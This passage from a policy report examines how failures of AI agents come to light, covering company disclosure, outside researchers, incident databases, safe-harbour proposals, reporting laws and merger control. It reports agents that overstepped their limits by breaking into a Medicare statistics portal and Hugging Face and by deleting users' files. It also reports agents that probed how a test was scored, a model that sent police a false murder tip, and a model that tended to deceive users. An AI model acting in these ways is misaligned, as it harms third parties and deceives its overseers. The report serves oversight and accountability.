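Public records showed what the agents requested, but not what instructions they had or why they changed tactics. Cable and colleagues think the agents may have learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, which OpenAI could check. They say the evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

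### Australia and the Medicare portal

The same public records contained no sign of the most serious Australian case. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, failed to get data from the Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

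Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the disclosure, based on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of "billions" of agent runs. The company waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and Anthony Albanese announced it on 23 September.

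Of the 96 days before the public learned of the breach, 83 passed before OpenAI told anyone in the Australian government, and 13 more passed before the government told the public. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports Albanese's complaint about the delay. OpenAI apologised on 29 September. It said it had wanted to give a full account first, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings. The government also cared about timing. In the messages, its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

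OpenAI had found incidents at four Australian bodies, but decided that the one at the Institute of Health and Welfare didn't meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Cable and colleagues, working outside the company, described activity at the same institute as an attempted hack. The agents may have done more there than OpenAI recognised, or the two groups may have disagreed about what counts as an attempted hack. If nobody outside OpenAI had looked, the company's judgement would have been final.

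Transluce discovered the failed attempt but not the successful breach, which was found in OpenAI's own logs. Public traces are a poor guide to severity, because an agent that succeeds quickly may leave fewer of them than one that keeps failing.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's case is the clearest example of a failure that only the company could have identified. During an automated test, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the form there to claim that it might have seen someone matching the suspect's description, although the page didn't include one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data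 and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

Philadelphia police had the fake murder tip from the start, but it went to spam and nobody passed it to investigators. Even a detective who read it would have had no obvious reason to suspect that an AI model had sent it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company published its account on 9 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police department issued a statement the same day criticising the company for taking two months to report the incident.

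Nearly all of that delay came before detection. Anthropic took 72 days to find the problem and another 11 to tell the public, while OpenAI took 54 days to find the Australian Medicare breach and another 42 to disclose it. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within, say, two weeks of discovering them would have made OpenAI's disclosure much earlier but hardly affected Anthropic's.

### What companies publish without being caught

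In other cases the company was the first to disclose the failure. According to Smalley and Greig, Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations, which it didn't name. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers a fuller account that includes four incidents. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left models connected to the internet although they had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic notified everyone affected and released the transcript of one test so that others could build on its analysis, which gave outsiders more evidence than a summary would.

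That search was for models that had reached the open internet by mistake. It would probably have missed the false police tip, since Haiku was supposed to be on real websites. A company can miss failures it hasn't thought to look for, even when it searches hundreds of millions of records.

OpenAI responded to the wiki episode with a policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September. It sets out what kinds of misbehaviour the company will disclose and came with six reports from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for staff to report problems internally. The framework is voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws wouldn't have covered these events, so for most of them OpenAI decides by its own criteria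 what to tell the public.

Companies more often notify affected organisations privately than publish their agents' failures. *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that OpenAI had contacted dozens of affected organisations, including governments and universities. Each could then fix its systems, but nobody else could learn from the case unless that organisation chose to speak publicly.

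Outside testers have had similar failures. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test run by the evaluation company Irregular, again because someone had mistakenly connected the test to the internet. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that a taxpayer-funded AI Safety Institute found on 28 July that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations, and that the institute contained the incident within about an hour. Outside testing evidently doesn't prevent such accidents, but it means a second organisation has the logs and a chance to speak publicly about what happened.

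### Who may test, and who may publish

Public traces do little to reveal faults that stay inside a product. To find those faults, an outsider has to use the product and attack it, usually on terms the company sets.

*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red, follows one such fault over nearly three years. Early in 2023 the blog's author found that an attacker could make ChatGPT leak data without the user clicking anything. He reported it by email, because OpenAI had no bug bounty yet, and found "little traction or appetite to fix the problem". Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, had the same weakness, and Microsoft fixed it that May. OpenAI added its first protections in December. It later published a paper on newer ones, and he praised its transparency.

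He didn't need source code to find the fault or to compare how two companies responded. But outsiders have to attack the product again to judge whether such a repair works. With OpenClaw, anyone can read the code changes that fixed its flaws.

OpenAI opened a bug bounty in April 2023. Its original rules excluded attempts to make a model produce harmful text, on the grounds that such problems aren't separate bugs that an engineer can fix directly. Researchers also had to keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI authorised publication. Both rules are understandable. OpenClaw has a similar exclusion for prompt injections that cross no security boundary, and publishing an attack before the flaw is fixed puts users at risk. On a closed product, however, a scope rule can also determine what outsiders may test. Terms of service commonly forbid users to reverse-engineer the software or get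 around its safeguards, so a researcher who goes beyond the bounty's scope may lose their account.

For outside researchers testing agents, permission may now matter more than access to source code. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without reading their code. Researchers could use such models to test closed agents, but nobody may lawfully attack a company's servers without its consent. A person who installs OpenClaw at home can test that copy without anyone else's permission.

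A company can also invite outsiders in. After the break-in, OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the terms:

- The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two, and OpenAI invited them back twice to answer questions and provide more data.
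- OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside their remit.
- METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, where the investigators' private report had contained more than 100.
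- METR could describe these terms and state whether the removals mattered. It said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

In its first statement, OpenAI described the agents as seeking the test's solutions. But METR, which had access to more than a thousand full transcripts, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, which public records could not have established.

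METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They write that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The terms of the investigation also left open whether OpenAI should have acted on its warnings in May and June, which may be the question outsiders most wanted answered.

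| Outside examiner | Permission to test | Records available | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with their own copy of OpenClaw | Not needed | Their own, in full | None from the licence |
| Bounty researcher on a closed agent | Within the stated scope | What the product displays | Usually confidential at first |
| METR at OpenAI | By invitation | Transcripts OpenAI supplied | OpenAI could redact |
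| Transluce, using public records | Not needed | Traces on other sites | None from OpenAI |

### Dots and Muse beside OpenClaw

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in September 2026, are personal agents like OpenClaw, but they run on their makers' servers. Customers see the results, such as a sent email or a card charge, and whatever account of the agent's steps the interface provides. OpenClaw's users can repeat a failed task under controlled conditions, but customers of Dots and Muse can do so only if the company allows it.

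A low count of published advisories is poor evidence that a hosted agent has few flaws. If OpenAI finds a flaw in Dots, it can repair its own servers, and customers have no new version to install, so it has little reason to publish an advisory. Advisory counts are therefore an unreliable way to compare Dots and Muse with OpenClaw, which had 73 advisories at about three months old, roughly the age of Dots and Muse now.

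The number of users also matters. Suppose two agents fail equally often per user and each has 50 published failures, but one has ten times as many users. That agent will have had about ten times as many failures, so the share of its failures that became public is about a tenth of the other's. GitHub stars don't measure how many people run OpenClaw, because they count bookmarks.

OpenClaw's advisories overwhelmingly concern its code, while nearly everything the public learned about OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in these months concerned their behaviour, mostly in tests. Comparing OpenClaw's 535 advisories with OpenAI's six misalignment reports would therefore mean comparing different kinds of fault. A fairer comparison would give each agent the same tasks. Yashar's experiment, in which OpenClaw received phishing emails in a mailbox full of invented secrets, would also work on a hosted agent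 if the company's terms allow it.

Hosting makes an agent's failures easier for the company running it to find. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched billions of runs and found the Medicare breach. Nobody could do this for OpenClaw, because its logs are stored on thousands of separate machines. If an OpenClaw agent had broken into the same portal from someone's home, its owner might never have noticed, and no central review would have found it later. But outsiders have a harder time detecting a hosted agent's failures, so what the public learns depends much more on whether the company publishes them.

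### What incident databases capture

Databases of AI incidents do little to reduce this dependence, because they mostly collect what has already become public. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels news stories as incidents or hazards and summarises them with AI. Its entry on the July break-in, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 6 August, three weeks after Hugging Face's announcement.

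Some entries in the OECD's incident monitor don't describe failures. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (OECD, 2026) covers the launch of a model, which the monitor included because of what the model might do. A count of entries per company would partly measure press coverage. It would also miss most of OpenClaw's record, since a code flaw that a maintainer repairs before anyone exploits it causes no incident.

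The monitor does pick up failures that ordinary users notice. According to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), in July a new OpenAI model deleted people's files and entire working databases without their consent. The affected users could see that their files were gone without any special access. OpenAI had already warned of such risks.

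The entry attributes the deletions to the model's misinterpretation of instructions and permissions, which is a plausible reading of a news article. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes the evidence needed to test that reading. The paper traces incidents to a chain of causes: how developers trained and designed the system, what inputs and conditions it met, and where it went wrong in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Each possible cause needs its own evidence. To tell a misread instruction from a faulty permission check, an investigator would need the user's request, the agent's log and details of the tool that deleted the files. The company holds most of this evidence when it hosts the agent, and almost none of it appears in a database built from news stories.

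### Whether only severe or visible failures surface

Failures of company-run agents have become public even when they were not severe. The posts on the German wiki resembled spam, the attempts on Data USA and the Education Department failed, and the false police tip went unread. Sceptics of company disclosure often claim that the public hears only about failures that are severe or that outsiders can see, and these cases contradict the part about severity.

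Whether outsiders can see a failure matters more, but failures can become public even when they can't. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI announced in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model tended to deceive users. No outsider could have known this about an unreleased model. OpenAI's account of its missed warnings also covers events inside its network. Still, most of the voluntary disclosures came after an outside event had drawn attention. The Hugging Face break-in led to the review that found the Medicare breach, and criticism over the wiki came days before OpenAI published its framework.

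To count as "externally visible", a failure must also leave a trace that outsiders can find and recognise as an agent's. A trace outside the company is not enough, since the Philadelphia police held the false tip for over two months, and the Education Department's site received 200,000 requests that the department did not publicly connect to AI agents.

Nobody can test the claim properly using only published cases, because they leave out the failures that were never published. Ecologists have a method for a similar problem, which is estimating how many animals live in a forest when they can catch only some of them. In an invented example, a company's review of its logs finds 40 failures, outside researchers find 25, and ten are on both lists. The researchers therefore found a quarter of the company's 40. If they also found a quarter of the failures the company missed, there were about 100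 failures in total, and about 45 are on neither list.

The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, but both would tend to find agents that make thousands of requests. That increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Outsiders would still get a rough minimum, which they don't have now. The company would have to publish its whole list, including cases it considers too minor to disclose, like the one at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

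The public traces that researchers used in 2026 may soon become rarer. OpenAI has blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and now gives agents stored copies of web pages. Anthropic has switched off live access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. These precautions are sensible and should prevent harm to other people's systems. But an agent that behaves just as badly in its next test will leave nothing on a wiki or in a web archive, so outsiders will hear of it only from the company.

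Personal agents leave few public traces for a different reason. They work inside people's private accounts. If a hosted agent deletes a folder, its user will probably notice and may complain in public, as users of GPT-5.6 did. But a misdirected email may go unnoticed, and the only complete record will be on the company's servers.

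## Rules and commitments that could keep agents open to outside scrutiny

When the only complete record of an agent's failures is on a company's servers, outsiders depend on what the company has promised to reveal and what the law requires it to reveal. Companies' existing promises are mostly about code, and most existing laws require them to report severe incidents to an authority that usually keeps the reports confidential. Merger control could in theory make promises binding, but it rarely applies to deals as small as those for agent projects.

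### Foundations

A project's owner can give its code, name and repository to a foundation before any buyer appears. A company that later hires the lead developer gets that person's time but can't freeze the repository on its own, the way Cursor froze Continue's. This mainly protects community red-teaming, because outsiders keep a version they can install and attack.

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with three projects, and it had ten by October 2026, as Deutscher reported. One of the original three, goose, is a complete agent from the payments company Block, but many of the others are formats and components. In October, OpenAI donated a common template for connecting software to models, Anthropic donated its format for skills, and Hugging Face and Alibaba donated tools for managing sandboxes. Companies have good business reasons to share formats and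 components, which help products work together. But reading the format for skills doesn't help an outsider see how a closed agent uses them.

The Agentic AI Foundation says that its technical committee has one seat for each of its eight Platinum members, the highest tier, and that anyone may watch the committee's meetings. These members include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. No single company can dictate to the others, but all five sell agents, and none would gain much from a rule that obliged members to publish failures. The foundation's working group on "observability and traceability" could take a less contentious step and agree on a log format that includes the fields auditors need.

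NVIDIA's gift of OpenShell, open-source software for running agents under security controls, has more direct value for security researchers. NVIDIA donated it in November 2026 to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation, so that the community could "build, inspect, and improve" it (Kelly, *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia*, 2026). Outsiders can check how OpenShell enforces limits on an agent, but not which limits a particular company has set. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the same week. His successor may care less about open source, but NVIDIA can't easily take back a project it has given away.

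A foundation can't make anyone keep working on the code, as the decline of Apache OpenOffice showed. It also has no control over a hosted product that a company builds from the code.

### Licences and promises

An irrevocable licence lets people keep using the versions an owner has already published. The Apache 2.0 licence contains the word "irrevocable", and lawyers generally consider the MIT licence irrevocable too, although it doesn't use the word. If a buyer objects to a researcher's copy of an old release, the researcher can rely on the licence in court. But neither licence obliges the owner to publish anything new.

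The Affero General Public License (AGPL), which Elastic and Redis both adopted after their disputes over forks, goes further. Anyone who modifies AGPL software and lets people use it over a network has to offer them the modified source code. So a company that hosted its own version of an AGPL agent framework would have to offer users that code, even if it had only hired the framework's creator. It could still keep the model and the logs private. Normally only the copyright holders can enforce the licence, and a buyer that owns all of the copyright can exempt itself. The licence would therefore protect an agent project from future buyers only if the project's many contributors kept their copyright. The project would probably lose some commercial users, since companies such as Google forbid their staff to use AGPL code.

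Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs, has had stronger protection since 1998. Its maker, Trolltech, signed an agreement with KDE, a community whose desktop software depends on Qt, and the two set up a foundation. If Qt's owner stops publishing it under open licences, the foundation may release the code under a licence that lets anyone build on it. The agreement stays valid after a sale, merger or bankruptcy, and it remained in force when Nokia bought Trolltech in 2008 and Digia bought Qt in 2012.

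However, the agreement lets the owner delay publication by up to 12 months. Since 2021, Qt's owner has used this delay to give paying customers its long-term support releases first. A year's delay would make most of an agent's code useless to outside testers. An agent project could adopt a similar agreement with a shorter delay and require the owner to publish security tests, advisories and vulnerability reports too. Such an agreement would have prevented Oracle from withholding MySQL's tests, or at least given somebody standing to object.

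No such party backs OpenAI's promises about Promptfoo. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but a promise to keep supporting an open-source project is too vague to make a strong case. The founders may have written firmer terms into the sale, but the people entitled to enforce those terms now work for OpenAI.

| Commitment | Who can enforce it | What it leaves out |
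|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | Anyone with a copy, if the owner objects to its use | Later versions |
| AGPL with many copyright holders | Any of those copyright holders | The model, the logs and separate programs |
| Transfer to a foundation | The foundation, which controls the name and repository | Developers' time and companies' hosted versions |
| Agreement like Qt's | The foundation that signed it | Anything not listed in the agreement |
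| Public promise | A consumer-protection authority, if the promise misled customers | Nearly every later change of plan |

In the US, a state attorney general can also sue charities, including the OpenClaw Foundation, if they misuse their assets. The Linux Foundation has less of this oversight because it is a trade association, whose legal purpose is to serve its members' common business interests.

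### Protection for people who test agents

Researchers whose tests go beyond what a model company permits can lose their accounts, even when the agent they are testing is open source. Someone who attacks their own copy of OpenClaw sends hostile prompts to a model, and the company that runs the model may suspend them for breaking its usage policy.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* sets out the best-known proposal, from 2024. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people for good-faith research, even if the results expose it to criticism. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. In return, researchers must respect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven leading developers the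 research team assessed offered comprehensive protection.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes immunity only for researchers who can show afterwards that they followed published rules. This answers the objection that criminals would call themselves researchers. The paper also points out that, without waiting for legislation, companies can publish explicit permission to test, promise not to retaliate, and accept reports about many kinds of harm. Accepting a wider range of reports matters most for agents, because ordinary vulnerability programmes are designed for faults that an engineer can patch.

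In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, offered them a standard text for authorising good-faith tests of their AI systems (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). A company that adopts it can authorise tests of its own systems only. An agent that reads email, books travel and pays by card uses several other companies' systems, so a realistic test might need permission from all of them.

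US law protects research into security flaws more clearly than research into other behavioural failures. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on software, with an exemption for security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* concludes that research for other purposes probably still risks liability under this law, and possibly under anti-hacking law. A researcher looking for a way to steal an agent's passwords is doing security research, but one measuring how often the agent deletes files without being asked may not be.

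The EU has gone furthest in writing a safe harbour into official rules. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains how makers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to those models and not to retaliate against them for what they find. The companies may delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days, unless publishing them would materially increase the risk. But the company selects the evaluators, and the code covers only large-scale risks from models, which leaves out most of what goes wrong with a personal agent.

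Companies have also offered some bounties for behavioural faults, usually limited to a narrow range. Anthropic has paid for methods that get past its models' safeguards on weapons and cyberattacks. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to anyone who could make ChatGPT's agent answer a set of dangerous biology questions. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so the programme could improve the product without adding to outside scrutiny.

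Some confidentiality is reasonable, because a published prompt injection can be used immediately against everyone who uses the agent, and the developer may need months to reduce its success rate. But some faults have no complete fix, and if researchers had to wait for one, they could never publish. Security researchers solved a similar problem years ago by setting fixed deadlines, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not a fix exists. The same approach could work for agents if researchers first published the failure and how often it occurs, and withheld the exact wording of the attack for longer.

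None of these protections depends on who owns the agent, so they work equally well after a purchase or a hiring deal. But they don't cover everyone who learns of a failure. California's AI safety law protects certain employees who report dangers, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluators aren't protected from retaliation. The law therefore would not have protected METR's staff, who worried that a harsh report might lose them future invitations.

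### Incident reports and who receives them

In July 2025 only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since introduced the same kind of requirement, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The three state laws cover developers of "frontier models", trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and impose the heaviest duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

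| Law | Deadline for reporting | Recipient | What the public can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | AI Office | Summaries of companies' safety frameworks and model reports |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual report from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | New state office for digital innovation | Anonymised annual report from 2028 |
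| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Redacted annual audits from 2028 |

California and New York exempt the incident reports from their public records laws. California officials may share them with legislators and the governor, though those copies may omit trade secrets, CalMatters (2025) reported. Both states will give the public combined figures without company names, so readers might learn how many incidents occurred but not whether several involved the same agent. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's office must send its report to the governor and legislative leaders.

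Incident reports can be very short. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists four required items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it arose from internal use of a model. California's law has the same list, in the copy published by Counsel Stack. The EU code requires much more, including the chain of events, the harm, a root cause analysis, and any patterns in near misses. The company must also update the authority every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An investigator could learn from these reports, but they go to the AI Office.

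Members of the public can also report incidents to the state offices. In California and New York, the office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review anyone else's, so someone who notices a dangerous agent failure might achieve more by publishing it.

The definitions exclude most agent failures before confidentiality becomes an issue. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the three state laws on the July break-in at Hugging Face. The laws recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires all of the following:

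- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in might meet the first two conditions but was least likely to meet the third. So state law arguably didn't require OpenAI to report an agent that had broken into another company. A misdirected email or a deleted database would be even less likely to require a report. To know whether they must report, companies also have to judge whether a model was deceptive, but the investigation needed to settle that may happen only after a report.

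The EU's definition is broader and includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The Act still requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but only the code's signatories have committed to its exact deadlines.

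European officials have also been able to demand information since 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter arguing that the strictest duties still depend on companies' own declarations, so the EU needs the capacity to check them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

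An acquisition can increase this kind of official oversight. Amendments in July 2026 gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built on a model from the same company, and it receives those companies' serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This does not cover an independent agent that runs on someone else's model. If OpenAI bought such an agent and ran it on an OpenAI model, the AI Office would become its supervisor, and officials could then know more about the agent even if the public knew less. A hiring deal that left the agent with a foundation would not bring it under the AI Office's supervision.

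Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped in later negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor examines whether the company complied with the law and had adequate internal controls, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A company could pass even if its agents regularly made harmful mistakes, as long as those mistakes were unrelated to catastrophic risk.

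A different EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, covers ordinary code flaws. Under its original timetable, companies that sell software in the EU must publish information about fixed vulnerabilities once an update is available, starting in December 2027. That would legally require the makers of many commercial products to do part of what OpenClaw does voluntarily. The Act has lighter rules for foundations that support open-source software. It generally doesn't cover services that run entirely on a company's servers, so a company could avoid the duty to publish by moving an agent's users to its cloud.

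Federal rules could replace the state deadlines. California and New York may accept a federal reporting standard instead of their own if it is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that uses this option in New York must still send the state a copy of each report, according to the New York State Senate. Both states can accept a federal standard even if the federal authority does not publish the reports. Lawsuits might reveal more, because courts can force companies to hand over logs, some of which become public.

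Companies object that reporting costs money and takes engineers away from the emergency. Reporting four short items can't cost a company with $500 million in revenue much. Having to investigate and explain every failure would be expensive, and could be impossible for a small open project. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a fuller report after the incident, with periodic reports for less urgent cases. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that firms that search hard for failures don't look worse than firms that don't search. Combining and anonymising reports would make reporting easier for companies, but it would also prevent customers from comparing agents. A compromise would be to keep reports confidential for a fixed period, then publish them with the company's name but without personal data or working attacks.

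### Merger control

Competition authorities can block a purchase or attach conditions to it. In the EU, they assess whether the deal would significantly impede effective competition. Harm to competition can include lower quality and less choice as well as higher prices, so an authority could in principle count lost scrutiny as part of that harm.

The European Commission examined a similar problem when Oracle, the leading seller of commercial databases, wanted to buy Sun and with it MySQL. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in September 2009 and sent Oracle formal objections in November. On 14 December Oracle published ten five-year pledges, including promises to keep releasing new versions of MySQL under its open licence, to publish the source code free of charge, and to spend more on development than Sun had. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions on 21 January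 2010.

The Commission found that MySQL and Oracle's main database competed only in parts of the market. It considered PostgreSQL, another open-source database, a credible alternative, and thought forks of MySQL might also come to compete with Oracle. It also took the pledges into account. Openness mattered in this analysis because it kept alternatives available to customers. The Commission did not assess whether outsiders could check MySQL's security fixes.

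Oracle stopped publishing new MySQL tests in 2012, about halfway through the five years its pledges covered. It continued to publish the source code, and the pledges did not mention tests or details of security fixes. Even if they had, the Commission could not have fined Oracle for breaking them, as it can with formal commitments, because it had not made them conditions of approval. A fork did provide competition, as the Commission had predicted, but this did not lead Oracle to publish the tests again.

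When Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, the Commission accepted that privacy can be part of the quality on which companies compete. An authority could say the same about how well outsiders can examine an agent, if customers choose agents partly for that reason, as businesses that have to prove their agents are safe might. But a merger review would give little weight to people who aren't customers, such as someone whose website an agent attacked.

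The Commission has also imposed open-source conditions. To get approval for its purchase of VMware in 2023, Broadcom had to give a competitor, Marvell, and possible new entrants access to the source code of certain storage drivers under an irrevocable open-source licence, so that Marvell's hardware could keep working with VMware's software. The condition did not cover Bitnami's packages, which later went behind a paywall. An authority can only require openness that solves the competition problem it has found. For example, it could make the promise to keep Pierre's libraries open a condition of OpenAI's purchase of Pierre, but only after showing that closing them would harm competition.

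Many agent deals are too small for automatic review. The main EU threshold requires at least two of the companies to each have annual EU sales of more than €250 million. In the US in 2026, companies generally have to report deals worth more than $133.9 million to the authorities. At the reported prices, CrowdStrike's purchase of Fiddler is above that figure and its purchase of Dreadnode is below it. US authorities can investigate smaller deals if they learn of them.

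Hiring deals are even harder for merger authorities to review, though they sometimes can. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid to license its models. The UK's competition authority treated this as a merger and cleared it. The European Commission also regarded it as a merger but dropped the case after a court ruling limited its power over deals below the merger thresholds. OpenAI, by contrast, hired one person, Steinberger, and OpenClaw's code remained available to everyone, so an authority would struggle to identify a business that had changed hands.

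Openness conditions could also discourage companies from supporting open projects at all. A buyer that expects to publish its tests and advisories for years will offer less money, or buy a closed competitor instead. Founders who hope to sell might then keep their code closed from the start. Some projects, like TensorZero, would find no buyer and stop. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, but it's a good reason not to impose duties only on companies that buy open projects. A duty to report failures or allow outside tests could apply to every company that runs an agent for many users, whether it built the agent, bought it or hired its creator. Buying an open project would then add no duties, and companies couldn't avoid the rules by hiring its creator instead.
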